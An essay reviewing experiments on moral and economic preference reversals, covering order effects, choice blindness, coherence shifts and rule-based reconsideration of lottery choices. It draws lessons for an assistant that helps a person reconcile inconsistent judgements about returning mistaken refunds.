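Barak-Corren and colleagues suggest that joint evaluation leads people to look for a principle they can state. The intention principle is harder to put into words than "save the most lives" or "do no harm". In an earlier study they cite, researchers asked people to justify their different answers to cases like these, and only a small minority clearly appealed to intention. As a result, people may split between two simple, opposing rules and abandon the subtler view. The researchers also consider that some people may have done nothing simply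 because choosing between two ways of killing someone is unpleasant, and people often avoid unpleasant choices.

If they are right about the search for a principle, joint evaluation has a drawback for an assistant. A view that someone can't put into words isn't always a mistake, and many philosophers defend the intention principle. Suppose the principal is stricter about the small shop because its owner served her personally and trusted her, but she has never thought of it in those terms. When the assistant puts the two refunds side by side, she immediately thinks of "return everything" and "keep everything" but not of her actual reason. She may then settle on one of those simple rules and sincerely report that her answers are now consistent.

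### Joint evaluation can also remove a bias

In other experiments, joint evaluation seems to have stopped people from being swayed by considerations they would rather ignore. Barak-Corren and colleagues describe a hiring study by Iris Bohnet, Alexandra van Geen and Max Bazerman. Employers preferred men for mathematical tasks and women for verbal ones when they assessed candidates one at a time, but chose by performance when they compared candidates directly. Few of them would have defended the stereotype as a reason, so the joint choices look like a better guide to what they believed.

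Other cases are harder to classify. In an older experiment, one job offer paid $75,000, the same as similar candidates got, and another paid $85,000 while similar candidates got $95,000. People liked the equal offer better when they saw the offers separately, but preferred the larger salary when they saw both. The comparison may have freed them from envy, or it may equally have distracted them from a concern about fairness that they would have felt every day in the job.

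Bartels (2008) asked people about policies that would knowingly harm a resource to prevent greater harm to it, and about letting the greater harm happen. Belief in moral rules influenced participants who judged one decision at a time, but when participants judged both together, their approval depended on the total harm, not on whether someone did or allowed it. In the boxcar experiments, however, joint evaluation seems to have led more people to refuse to do harm at all, so it doesn't push people towards one moral theory in every setting. In *Moral preference reversals*, Landy, Lemli and colleagues found across six studies with 719 people that even the ranking of two actions in sacrificial dilemmas can reverse when researchers change how they present the cases or ask for the judgement.

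An assistant therefore can't simply treat the joint answers as the real ones, and it can't tell which kind of pair it is dealing with. But it can ask how the cases differ before it asks whether the answers are consistent. If it first invites the shop owner to describe each refund separately and say what stood out about it, she may mention her trust before she starts looking for a rule that covers both.

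### Which answer gave way, and did it last?

An inconsistency score measures how far apart two ratings are, but not which of them changed. Suppose again that the principal gives the small shop a 6 and the retailer a 2. Her score would fall by the same amount whether she finished with two 6s, two 2s or two 4s. But the assistant would return both refunds after two 6s and neither after two 2s. Two 4s would be the hardest result to interpret, because she may have found a reason for an intermediate view or may only have wanted the numbers to match.

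The results in *Fallible but improvable* don't distinguish between these outcomes. Comparing the average rating of each case before and after reconsideration would show whether people became stricter or more lenient. Also asking people how confident they were in round one could test Campbell and Kumar's idea that people revise the less tenable response. The boxcar experiments don't distinguish between the outcomes either, because they compared different people and nobody revised a verdict on either original case.

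The researchers judged the pairs to be equivalent, but it is also unclear how many participants agreed. Those who disagreed may be among the participants whose ratings stayed just as far apart in the second round, which happened in 25% to 37% of the pairs that were first rated differently. The consistency question doesn't identify them, since "yes, my answers are consistent" could mean that a participant has a reason for the difference or hasn't noticed the problem. Asking participants directly whether they see a difference that matters between the cases, as the assistant did with the refunds, would be better.

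Some participants may have revised their answers to please the researchers. Being asked the same questions again a few minutes later suggests that something was wrong with the first answers, and seeing two similar stories on one screen makes it fairly clear what. If a wish to please had been the main cause, the third group, which received the most obvious hint, should have removed many more of its inconsistencies than the second. It didn't, which is some evidence against this explanation, but the second group may have already understood the less obvious hint. The researchers could measure the problem by telling some participants that they expect people to change their answers, and others that they expect people to keep them. An assistant can't run that comparison on one person, and that person may care more about the assistant's good opinion than a survey participant cares about a stranger's.

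Finally, both rounds took place within one short online session, so the results can't show whether the revisions lasted. The researchers could contact the same people a month later and show them the cases separately again. If the ratings had drifted apart, people would have been consistent only while they could see both cases. An assistant would then have to decide whether to trust the ratings people gave when they saw the cases separately or together. The assistant itself will meet the cases separately, because it will be asked about the retailer's £50 without the small shop's for comparison.

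## Experiments in which order, counterexamples or false feedback change verdicts

People also change their moral answers when nobody has pointed out an inconsistency. Hearing a different case first, a single awkward example, or a false report of what they said earlier can each change their answer. An assistant could cause any of these changes by accident, and the new verdict might then look like a revision the principal made for good reasons.

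### The case that comes first

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, tested whether the order of cases affects professional philosophers' judgments as much as other people's. In each pair of cases, one person dies and five live. In a Switch case the death is a side effect, as when someone diverts a runaway boxcar onto a track where one man is standing. In a Push case someone uses the death as a means and touches the victim, for example by pushing him in front of the boxcar. Participants rated each act on a seven-point scale from extremely good to extremely bad. The table shows how many gave both acts the same rating.

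| | Switch first | Push first |
|---|---|---|
| People without an advanced degree | 53% | 68% |
| Academics in other fields | 55% | 71% |
| Philosophers | 54% | 73% |
| Those with a PhD and a background in ethics | 50% | 75% |

For a second study in 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone judged a Switch case and either a Push case or a Drop case, in which a lever opens a trapdoor under the victim. These are the average ratings, where 7 is the worst:

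| | When shown first | When shown second |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 |

People thought much worse of flipping the switch after they had judged one of the other cases, but judging the switch first made them only slightly more lenient about pushing. As a result, 45% rated Push and Switch alike when Push came first, compared with 24% when Switch came first. For Drop and Switch, 70% rated the two alike when Drop came first, compared with 46% when Switch came first.

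An earlier paper, *Order effects in moral judgment* (2012), had proposed a stricter pattern in which order affects only verdicts on acts people normally accept, and only when a case they find unacceptable comes immediately before. The small shifts for Push and Drop don't fit these restrictions, but the largest shift was in the predicted direction. If refunds work the same way, the principal will be harder on the large retailer when the assistant asks about the small shop first, as it did.

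### Expertise and reflection did not help

In their 2015 study, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and different versions of each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long as the others. They also rated the two cases alike less often (39% versus 54%), so the instructions affected their verdicts. But the order of the cases influenced them as much as it influenced the other participants.

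Knowing the subject didn't reduce the effect of order either. Of the philosophers, 77% already knew the trolley problem (the family of puzzles these cases belong to) and the related moral principle, and 40% said they had held a stable opinion about them before the study. Neither group was less affected by order. Among philosophy professors who specialised in ethics, 26% rated the cases alike when Switch came first and 56% when it came second. The change was smaller among the other philosophers, from 42% to 52%, but the difference between the specialists and the others could be due to chance.

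Rini, in *How not to test for philosophical expertise*, finds such results puzzling, because someone who has taught the trolley problem for years should report the opinion she formed long ago, which the order of survey questions can't change. Rini suggests that the affected philosophers may never have settled on an answer, or may know that their reactions vary. If so, they did not give the considered judgements that Rawls wanted moral theories to rest on. She also points out that order affected only a minority in the 2012 study. The researchers estimated that order changed whether a philosopher endorsed a related moral principle in 42% of cases.

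Her criticism was of the first study, and the second study included a question about stable opinions partly in response. The answers make her explanation less likely but don't rule it out, because professionals may not like to describe their own opinions as unstable. Either way, the result is discouraging for an assistant, because a principal who says "I made up my mind about this years ago" may be sincere and still give a different answer if the questions come in another order.

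The evidence that order changes people's general principles is less consistent. After judging the cases, participants in both studies said whether using a person's death as a means is worse than causing it as a side effect, as the doctrine of double effect holds. In the 2012 study, 62% of philosophers agreed when Switch came first and 46% when Push did, as if they had chosen a principle to match their verdicts. The second study did not reproduce this result (59% and 62%). But non-philosophers endorsed the doctrine more often after judging Push (60%) than after judging Drop (50%), although the two cases are equivalent under the doctrine. They may have been uneasy about the physical contact in Push and accepted the first principle that seemed to explain their unease. An assistant that asks for a general rule right after a vivid case could likewise get one that the person accepted only to explain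 their reaction to that case.

### Are people reasoning about consistency?

Campbell and Kumar cite order effects as evidence for their model of consistency reasoning. On their reading, someone first condemns pushing the man, then sees no relevant difference in the Switch case and concludes that flipping the switch is wrong too.

Rehren and Blunden object that Campbell and Kumar cite only three papers, including the two by Schwitzgebel and Cushman, and that none of the three was designed to study consistency reasoning. The experiments show that verdicts changed, but not why. Other researchers have proposed and tested at least two other explanations.

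Zachary Horne, Derek Powell and Joseph Spino proposed asymmetric updating in 2013. Suppose someone believes that in an emergency you should save as many lives as possible. If she reads the Push case first and finds pushing the man wrong, she loses some confidence in that belief, so she has less reason to approve of flipping the switch in the Switch case. If she reads the Switch case first, approving of flipping the switch agrees with what she already believes, so her belief and her verdict on pushing barely change.

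Wiegmann and Waldmann (2014), in *Transfer effects between moral dilemmas*, explain the asymmetry by what people notice. The Push case draws attention to the causal path from the act to the victim's death. The Switch case contains a similar path, but people who read it on its own tend to focus on the five who live. If they have just read the Push case, they notice the man on the side track and judge the act more harshly. The reverse order has little effect because people already notice the victim when they read the Push case first. They ran five experiments, with dilemmas from several domains, to test the theory's predictions about when verdicts would shift and in which direction.

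Of the three accounts, only Campbell and Kumar's requires the person to accept that the cases are morally similar. Researchers could test this account by asking participants whether they see a morally relevant difference between the cases. If participants who see one shift their verdicts just as much as those who don't, consistency reasoning isn't the main cause of the shift.

The asymmetry itself is compatible with Campbell and Kumar's account. They expect people to give up the less tenable of two responses, which for most people would be their approval of flipping the switch. Participants who get Switch first rate it before they see the push. They may well regret that rating afterward, but the researchers didn't ask for it again.

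The accounts also overlap, because someone who trusts a principle less after judging a case is responding to an inconsistency between the principle and their verdict. So the rival explanations don't show that people are indifferent to consistency, but they do remove the best evidence that people compare cases in the way the model describes. Rehren and Blunden add that results from trolley cases may not carry over to everyday moral questions.

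Another part of the 2015 study used more nearly equivalent cases. Participants chose between a safe programme and a gamble in a disaster, such as a disease expected to kill 800 people. The researchers described the outcomes either as people saved or as people who would die. On their first problem, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble when they read about deaths, compared with 32% for people saved. Everyone then faced a similar disaster described the other way, and their choices moved closer to an even split. Some people may have noticed that the problems were alike and repeated their answer, as Campbell and Kumar would predict.

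Advice to think about "different ways of describing the case" did not reduce the effect of the wording, but showing people the second description changed their choices. This supports the assistant's practice of presenting a second case, since people told to imagine one may not do so, or may imagine one that does not change their answer.

### When an order effect is reasonable

An order effect isn't always a mistake. In *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism*, Horne and Jonathan Livengood distinguish effects that remain once a person has seen every case from those that appear when she answers along the way. In the second situation, she may learn from the earlier cases, so it can be rational for her to judge a later one differently. For example, the small shop's case might remind the principal how little work it takes to send money back, and she could take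 that into account when she judges the retailer's case.

They also point out that order affects perception, yet we still trust our eyes. How much an order effect should worry us depends on its size and frequency. A shift of a full point on a seven-point scale, from one preceding case, seems large enough to matter. Schwitzgebel replied that philosophers are unlikely to learn anything new from cases they have known for years.

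That reply is weaker for an ordinary principal, who may never have thought about mistaken refunds. The assistant can allow for learning by asking her about the first case again after she has seen the others. If the small shop case taught her something that made her stricter about the retailer, she should reach much the same verdict after considering both cases in the opposite order. If her final verdicts still depend on which case came first, learning alone doesn't explain the difference.

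### How one counterexample can weaken a principle

The 2013 account of order effects assumed that one case can change a person's belief in a general principle. Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015), in *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, tested whether such a change lasts. They used the principle that when lives are at stake, you should use "whatever means necessary" to save as many people as possible. Most people strongly agree with it, but most also think that a surgeon may not kill one patient and use the organs to save five others (the Transplant case).

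In the first experiment, 195 people judged six short stories. The last story was Transplant for one group and a story with no moral content for the other. Everyone then rated the principle on an unmarked slider scored from 0 to 100. The researchers hid the principle among unrelated statements, such as one about laughing at jokes. About six hours later, 67 participants returned and rated it again.

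People who had read Transplant agreed with the principle less. Among those who returned, the gap between the groups was 0.79 standard deviations at first and 0.59 six hours later. These are medium to large effects, and the drop could be due to chance.

The researchers then ran a second experiment to test whether people revise the belief on their own or only when someone asks about it right after the story. Some participants read Transplant in the morning but did not rate the principle until the evening. Of 373 people, 117 completed both parts and remained in the analysis. The researchers measured the effect as the chance that a random person from the control group agreed with the principle more than a random person from the Transplant group, which would be 50% if there were no effect. In the evening, this chance was 80% for people who had also rated the principle in the morning and 67% for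 those who had not.

The change therefore occurred even when people were not asked about the principle straight away. Horne and colleagues found no reliable difference between the two Transplant groups' evening ratings and concluded that people revise such beliefs spontaneously. But the groups had only 36 and 26 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. The figure was lower for people who had not given a morning rating, so stating a revised belief may help it last.

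The experiments have other limits. About two thirds of the participants did not come back, although their first ratings resembled those of people who did. The researchers compared groups and did not measure anyone's belief before the story, so they could not tell which individuals changed. They also acknowledge that some people may have read "whatever means necessary" without thinking of murder. These people may have seen what the principle implies only after reading Transplant, and so corrected a statement they had never fully meant.

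The result is useful to an assistant that writes rules on a principal's behalf. Suppose the principal approves the rule "always return money someone has paid you by mistake". Before relying on it, the assistant should show her a case where following it seems wrong, such as returning money to a fraudster who will use it against other customers. If her agreement drops, she had approved more than she meant to. However, the assistant has some influence over her answer because it chooses the example. A counterexample to the opposite rule might reduce her agreement with that rule just as much, so the assistant should try both.

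People can also keep the principle by denying that the example is relevant to it. Horne and colleagues expect this response mainly when people hold a conviction strongly, and especially when they have expressed it in public. Beliefs about eating meat, which Horne discussed with Joshua Rottman and Caroline Lawrence in 2021, are likely to be harder to change than a principle about emergencies, because someone who stops believing that eating meat is acceptable has to change their diet. Hardly anyone will ever have to choose between six hospital patients.

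### Beliefs that move to fit the decision

Changing a verdict can also alter related beliefs. Keith Holyoak and Derek Powell (2016), in *Deontological Coherence*, describe moral judgement as a process in which verdicts, principles and factual beliefs adjust to each other until they fit. A belief can support a verdict, which can in turn strengthen the belief. These changes are called coherence shifts.

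Much of the evidence comes from legal decisions. In a 1999 study by Holyoak and Dan Simon, students first rated several separate arguments, including one about whether an electronic bulletin board is more like a newspaper or a telephone system. They then decided a lawsuit involving a company over a critical message posted on such a board. When they rated the arguments again, their ratings had moved towards whatever supported their verdict. Students who sided with the company now rated most of its arguments higher than before, even though the arguments concerned unrelated points. Their memories of their first ratings had shifted in the same direction.

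Moral arguments can also change people's factual beliefs. Brittany Liu and Peter Ditto found in 2013 that people who thought an act was wrong in itself also tended to expect less benefit and more harm from it. In one of their experiments, reading an essay about whether capital punishment is wrong in itself changed people's beliefs about its consequences, even though the essay did not discuss them.

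Such shifts weaken one of the checks on a revised verdict. Suppose the principal decides to return the retailer's £50 and explains that large firms take such losses out of their staff's wages. She may have believed this already, which would help explain her decision, or it may have started to seem likely only after she decided. For this reason, Daniels wanted background beliefs to have independent support. The assistant can look up how the firm handles errors and ask about such facts before asking for a verdict.

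Coherence shifts also give an assistant a good reason to keep a written record. If people's memories move towards their current opinions, the principal may honestly say she has always thought large firms deserve their money back, and only the record will show that she thought otherwise on Monday. The record needs to be accurate, because people often accept one that is wrong.

### Defending answers they never gave

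In 2005 the Swedish psychologists Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The researchers then used sleight of hand to give participants the rejected photograph, and asked them why they had chosen it. Most people didn't notice the switch, and many described what they liked about the face. The researchers called this choice blindness.

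Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg (2012) did something similar with moral opinions in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*. They gave 160 people in Sweden a paper survey on a clipboard and asked them to rate statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Some participants judged general principles and others judged topical issues, such as whether governments should monitor email to fight crime. When a participant turned the page, part of the sheet stuck to the back of the clipboard and exposed reversed versions of two statements. The ratings stayed the same, so someone who had strongly agreed that such surveillance should be forbidden now seemed to have strongly agreed that it should be permitted.

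The researchers asked participants to read some of the statements aloud and explain their ratings. Participants missed most of the reversals, and 69% of them missed at least one of the two. Many gave clear arguments for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier.

Some of these people may have held only weak opinions. A rating of 5 means the same whichever way the statement is worded, and changing a 6 into agreement with the opposite view misrepresents someone much less than changing a 9. Others may have noticed something odd and assumed that they had misread the question, which is sensible when the answer is in their own handwriting. A principal might assume the same when reading an assistant's notes, especially if the notes have been reliable for years.

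In a later study, *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), Strandberg and his colleagues asked 140 people for their opinions on political issues and secretly changed some of the answers to the opposite side. One group only had to confirm the altered answers, while the other also had to give reasons for them. Participants corrected about half of the changes. When asked the same questions later in the session and again a week afterwards, their opinions had moved towards the false answers. The shift was considerably larger among people who had given reasons. A second experiment with 232 people had the same results. People who did better on tests of analytical thinking corrected more of the changes, but people who were more involved in politics did not.

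The questions were political, and a week is a short time over which to track an opinion. Even so, the change lasted far longer than momentary confusion about a survey form would. The larger shift among people who had given reasons suggests that people come to see an answer as more their own when they defend it. In the kidney interviews, some people also changed their opinions when the interviewer asked for reasons, although nobody had given them false information.

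### Does choosing change preferences or reveal them?

Psychologists had claimed since the 1950s that even a free choice changes what people want. In Jack Brehm's classic experiment, published in 1956, women rated household products, chose one of two as a gift, and then rated them all again. The second time, they rated the chosen product higher and the rejected one lower. Many later studies used the same design and reached the same conclusion.

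Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed in 2010 that the result would appear even if choosing changed nothing. Ratings contain noise, so a person can give two products the same rating even though she likes one more. Her choice is then further evidence of which one she prefers. Suppose her lasting opinion of a toaster is 6 and of a lamp is 4, but on the first day she rates both 5. She chooses the toaster, and a week later she rates them 6 and 4. Her ratings are now two points apart, although her preferences haven't changed.

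The argument can be stated more generally. Let *u*(A) and *u*(B) be how much she really likes the two options, and let every rating equal the true value plus a random error that averages zero. If her first ratings are tied and she chooses A, the expected gap between her second ratings is

E[*u*(A) − *u*(B) | first ratings tied, A chosen].

The gap between a person's ratings of the chosen and rejected items is expected to widen as long as people tend to choose what they like more, so the experiment can't distinguish a choice that changed a preference from one that revealed it. Chen and Risen also had some people rate the items twice before choosing. The gap between the item they would later choose and the one they would reject widened between the two ratings, even though they had not yet chosen.

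One way to meet the objection is to include such a group and check whether the gap widens more when the choice comes between the ratings. Another is to use choices that can't reveal what people already prefer. In 2010, Tali Sharot and colleagues told people they were choosing between holiday destinations shown too briefly to see, when in fact no destinations were shown. People later gave higher ratings to the destinations they believed they had picked, but not to those a computer had picked for them. In 2021, Adi Enisman, Hila Shpitzer and Tali Kleiman combined the studies that avoid the statistical problem and found that choosing does change preferences, though modestly.

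False feedback also helps to separate the two explanations. If a participant really prefers one face and the researcher convinces her that she chose the other, her later ratings should, if anything, favour the first. Johansson and colleagues found in 2014 that people instead became more likely to choose the face they were falsely told they had picked.

A version of Chen and Risen's objection still applies when we look only at the altered answers people accepted. A participant may accept an altered answer because her first answer was a slip and the altered one is closer to what she thinks. Her opinion would then seem to have changed when it had only returned to her usual view. But this should have happened about equally in both of Strandberg's groups, so it doesn't easily explain why opinions moved further among the people who gave reasons.

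### Reading a person's answers back to them

An assistant that shows a principal her earlier answers is doing what Hall's team did, but without deliberately changing them. It can still record an answer wrongly. Suppose she said, "I'd probably keep it, I suppose, but I'd feel a bit odd about it," and the notes read, "Believes that keeping money from large firms is acceptable." If the assistant asks her to explain this belief, she may well do so, and a week later may hold it more firmly than when she first answered.

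The assistant should therefore read the person's answer back in her own words, along with the question, and ask whether the record is accurate before asking anything else. Her "yes" isn't proof, since people in these experiments confirmed answers they had never given. If the assistant later finds a mistake in the record, it should correct the entry, tell her about the mistake and ask the question again, because she may have argued for the misrecorded answer in the meantime.

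Choice blindness experiments give no reason to think that reading a principal's answers back to her misleads her when the record is accurate. Participants in those experiments changed their opinions after researchers deceived them, whereas a principal who reconsiders two answers she really gave has not been deceived. The experiments also don't show that people have no moral opinions of their own, since participants in the 2018 study corrected about half of the changes made to their answers. An accurate record may even protect the principal by stopping her memory from drifting towards her latest view.

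The experiments give a reason to be careful with explanations, whether or not the record is accurate. Many of Hall's participants argued well for positions they did not hold, so a fluent explanation is weak evidence of what led to a verdict. Asking people to explain an answer may also strengthen their commitment to it. To find out whether the principal still thinks she may keep the retailer's £50, the assistant should ask for her current verdict before asking her to defend the old one.

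An assistant's record of a person's answers can be accurate and still include one she gave by mistake. Asking her to justify that answer could have much the same effect as showing her an answer she never gave.

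## Economic experiments and health surveys in which people correct conflicting answers

Economists have studied how people respond to conflicts in their own choices, mostly using gambles. With gambles, researchers can state exactly which rule a pair of choices breaks, and they can pay participants according to their choices, which gives them a reason to care about their final answers. In a similar procedure, health researchers asked people to reconcile conflicting answers about the value of treating disease, then used the results in global statistics.

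### Choosing a rule before breaking it

Nielsen and Rehbeck (*When Choices Are Mistakes*, 2022) investigated whether people who break standard rules of rational choice mean to do so. They call a violation a mistake if the person would abandon it once she understood the rule and what her choices imply. Their main experiment, with 110 participants who were mostly Ohio State University students, had three steps.

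Participants first decided which rules they wanted their choices to follow. The researchers illustrated each rule with coloured circles that stood for unknown lotteries paying between $0 and $30. Under one rule, if you pick black from black, grey and white, you also get black when the choice is only between black and grey. A participant could apply the rule to the second choice or make that choice herself. Any decision might determine her payment, so adopting a rule she disagreed with could cost her money.

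Six of the rules were standard, and six were decoys that reversed them, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, you get C instead of A". Another six meaningless rules made the pairs harder to spot. Participants adopted the standard rules about 85% of the time and the decoys about 10%. People who simply agreed with whatever the researchers offered, or who wanted to avoid making choices, would have adopted the decoys too.

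In the second step, participants chose between actual lotteries that the researchers had designed to tempt them into breaking the rules. Wanting to follow a rule did not help people follow it. Those who had adopted a rule broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who hadn't, but the difference could be due to chance.

In the third step, each participant saw the conflicts between her rules and her choices. The screen showed a rule next to the choices that broke it and explained in neutral terms what she would have chosen if she had followed the rule. She could change a choice, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was.

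| | Standard rules (468 conflicts) | Decoy rules (124 conflicts) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed the choice to fit the rule | 47% | 20% |
| Dropped the rule | 13% | 35% |
| Left the conflict | 37% | 33% |
| Did both, or made a change that still broke the rule | 3% | 11% |

When participants resolved a conflict between one of their choices and a standard rule, they kept the rule and changed the choice about four times out of five. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many of the original choices were mistakes by the participants' own standards.

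The decoy results suggest that deference explains part of the 47%. In a fifth of the conflicts with a decoy, people changed a sensible choice to fit a rule that makes no sense. We can't simply subtract 20 from 47, because the few people who adopted decoys may have been more confused than the rest. The researchers therefore compared the two rates among participants who had adopted both a rule and its decoy. Even these people changed their choices more often in conflicts with the standard rule (40%) than in conflicts with the decoy (19%).

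### Why people leave conflicts unresolved

More than a third of the conflicts with standard rules remained at the end. Some participants may have thought about the conflict and decided to live with it, but one of the lottery questions suggests a simpler explanation:

| | Lottery A | Lottery B |
|---|---|---|
| Top prize | 85% chance of $9.75 | 90% chance of $9.75 |
| Middle prize | 5% chance of $9 | 5% chance of $1.50 |
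| Lowest prize | 10% chance of $1.25 | 5% chance of $1.25 |

Lottery B gives a better chance of the top prize than lottery A, the same 90% chance of at least $9, and a smaller chance of ending up with $1.25. For any amount, B is at least as likely as A to pay that much or more. A looks attractive because two of its prizes are large. The most popular rule in the experiment, which 90% of participants adopted, was to choose the lottery with B's advantage in such cases.

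According to the online appendix to *When Choices Are Mistakes*, 59 people who had adopted this rule chose A anyway. When shown the inconsistency, 20 switched to B, 11 dropped the rule, 27 changed nothing, and one made a change that didn't resolve the conflict. It is hard to think of a good reason for preferring A, so the 27 were probably not defending a considered view. They may not have understood why B is better, or may not have cared, since B pays only five cents more on average.

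Tiredness also seems to be one reason people leave conflicts unresolved. Participants left 31% of conflicts unresolved the first time they faced a conflict with a given rule and 40% the last time, although this increase could be due to chance. In another version of the experiment, people had to pay $1 to make a choice themselves, so they adopted more rules and faced more conflicts. In that version, the unresolved share rose from 33% to 65%, which is too large an increase to attribute to chance. For any given rule, fewer than half of the participants in the main experiment preferred the chance to reconsider to an extra $1.

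An assistant should therefore be careful when interpreting a conflict that the principal leaves unresolved. If it shows her twenty pairs of answers in one evening, she may not resolve the last few because she is tired.

People resolved conflicts most readily when they had answered the same question differently on two occasions. They made their answers match in 79% of these conflicts, and nobody dropped the rule that a repeated question should get the same answer. The researchers had picked lotteries of nearly equal value for these questions, so most of the differences were probably random. But people who made their answers match may only have shown that they like to be consistent, since they could have picked either lottery.

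### Following a rule without understanding it

Nielsen and Rehbeck also ran a shorter online experiment with 500 people. It focused on the independence axiom.

Suppose you can have $10 for certain or an 80% chance of $13.50. Now suppose there is first a 75% chance that you get nothing, whichever option you choose. Your options become a 25% chance of $10 or a 20% chance of $13.50. The axiom says this added risk should not change which option you prefer, but many people take the certain $10 in the first choice and the 20% chance of $13.50 in the second.

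Online, 75% of participants adopted the axiom and 25% adopted its decoy, so most people could still tell a sensible rule from a silly one. But once they had adopted a rule, they changed their choices in 31% of conflicts, whether the rule was the axiom or the decoy. They dropped the axiom in 24% of conflicts and the decoy in 22%. Even in the laboratory, responses to this rule and its decoy did not differ reliably. When a rule is this complicated, revising a choice to fit it is weak evidence that a person endorses it.

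The participants also took a test whose questions had tempting wrong answers. Those who scored below average changed their choices to fit the axiom about twice as often as they dropped it (36% versus 17%). Those who scored above average did each about equally often. People who changed their choices to fit the axiom made their first click after 28 seconds, compared with 41 seconds for people who dropped it.

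The researchers warn that these correlations are hard to interpret. Quick revisions might reflect a strong wish to follow the rule. People might also lean on a rule when they find a choice difficult, and one participant said they switched the choices that had troubled them most. Or people might defer to what they read on the screen. If the principal changes her verdict within seconds of hearing a principle, the assistant could ask her to put it in her own words before treating the new verdict as hers.

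### Asking whether two situations are alike

In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) gave 596 Cornell students hypothetical choices about investing for retirement, without presenting them with any rules. They described the same investments in several ways. For example, one screen might show a two-stage gamble, while another combined the stages and showed the overall chance of each outcome.

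When a student chose differently on two such screens, the program showed her both choices, and she said whether the situations were different enough to justify different choices or whether her choices should be the same. If she said they should be the same, she decided which choice to keep, though she could still leave both as they were or reverse both. This resembles what the assistant did with the two refunds, because the person decides whether the cases are alike before she decides which answer to change.

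About half of the pairs that students reviewed were placebos, in which their choices already matched. Among the 237 students who took part in a second session two to four weeks later, conflicting choices became consistent 46% of the time, but students changed matching choices only 1.9% of the time. So students rarely revised their answers merely because they were asked to look again. The placebos can't rule out a wish to please, though, because students with conflicting choices were told that they had chosen different options in the two questions. A student who wanted to look consistent would have revised those choices and left the placebos alone.

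The share of possible inconsistencies that students showed fell from 22.4% at the start of the first session to 8.4% at the end of the second. The share did not fall for one rule, which says that a choice should not depend on alternatives that are no longer possible. If students had only wanted to look consistent, we would expect violations of this rule to decline too. It seems more likely that some students thought such alternatives mattered.

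Benjamin and colleagues also asked some of the students why they had revised their choices. The most common answer, at 45.7%, was "I made a mistake when I first chose". Another 38.4% said that answering all the questions "made me change what I want", and 9.4% said that some options were equally good.

The first answer describes a preference that the student already had but failed to express. The second sounds more like a newly formed preference. The researchers take it as a sign that deliberation helped students understand their preferences better, which may be right, but a student whose preference was new would have picked the same answer. By the students' own account, fewer than half of the revisions corrected an initial mistake.

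The second session shows how often students made the same choices again. The typical student had six inconsistencies at the start of the first session and two at the end. The number had risen by the start of the second session, though not to its original level, and fell to one by the end. But people can be consistent within each session and still want different things from one session to the next. Among students who saw the same sums of money both times, 72.5% of initial choices matched across the sessions, as did 77.7% of final choices. Reconsideration therefore made choices somewhat more similar across the sessions, but more than a fifth of the final choices still differed. An assistant that checks only whether the principal's answers are consistent on one day could easily overestimate how settled they are.

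### When people hear arguments for the rule

In the 1950s, the French economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices that leads many people to break a rule closely related to the independence axiom. The table shows a version with 100 numbered tickets, one of which determines the prize.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice: A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
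| First choice: B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| Second choice: C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| Second choice: D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people choose A over B and D over C. The American statistician Leonard Savage argued that this is a mistake. In each choice, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever option you pick, so they can't be a reason to prefer either. Without those tickets, A is identical to C and B is identical to D, so anyone who picks A should also pick C.

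Savage himself picked A and D when Allais put such a problem to him. He later changed his mind and wrote, "In reversing my preference … I have corrected an error." Allais thought there was no error to correct, because giving up A means giving up the certainty of being rich, and C never offered that certainty.

In 1974 the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested whether ordinary people would follow Savage. Participants made both choices, read an argument against their choices, and then chose again. Few changed their choices, and breaking Savage's rule was still the most common response. The experiment had only 29 participants, and none of them could win the money.

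In their second experiment, Slovic and Tversky gave participants the arguments on both sides before they chose. Benjamin and colleagues call the results puzzling. People found the argument against Savage's rule more compelling, but in the Allais problem most of them followed the rule anyway. So an assistant can't assume that a principal who finds an argument convincing will follow it when judging the next case.

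A much later repetition of the first experiment had 147 participants and real payments. About 41% of them broke Savage's rule before reading the arguments, and about 41% did so afterwards, but many individuals switched. Of the 60 people who had broken the rule, 32 followed it after reading Savage's argument. Of the 87 who had followed it, 31 switched to Allais's pattern after reading his argument. An assistant that only argues for consistency would see only the first kind of change, and might conclude that reflection leads people to accept its rule.

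It isn't clear why these results differ from those of Nielsen and Rehbeck, whose participants mostly sided with the rule when they revised anything. One possible reason is that those participants had chosen the rule themselves, which the researchers hoped would keep them from changing their answers out of embarrassment in front of an expert. Another is that they chose it before seeing any case in which it seems wrong, and nobody then argued for breaking it. People who agreed that one should save lives by "whatever means necessary" became less sure after reading such a case, the one about the surgeon and the organs.

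The form of the discussion may also affect how people revise their answers. In 1968, Kenneth MacCrimmon talked through several rules of choice with business executives for about half an hour. Most of their choices either followed the rules from the start or did so after the discussion. Later researchers worried that he had steered the executives without meaning to, so they used written arguments instead. An assistant that talks to its principal could also steer them unintentionally.

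### Two questions about the value of a year of life

Participants in these experiments could always keep their conflicting answers, but the panel that weighed diseases for the Global Burden of Disease study in the 1990s had less freedom to do so.

The study, led by Christopher Murray and Alan Lopez, measured how much health the world's population loses to early death, illness and injury. To add these losses together, the researchers used a unit they called the disability-adjusted life year, which equals one lost year of healthy life. A year lived with a disease or disability counts as a fraction of a lost year, and this fraction is the condition's disability weight, *w*. The weight ranges from 0, for a condition no worse than full health, to 1, for a condition as bad as death.

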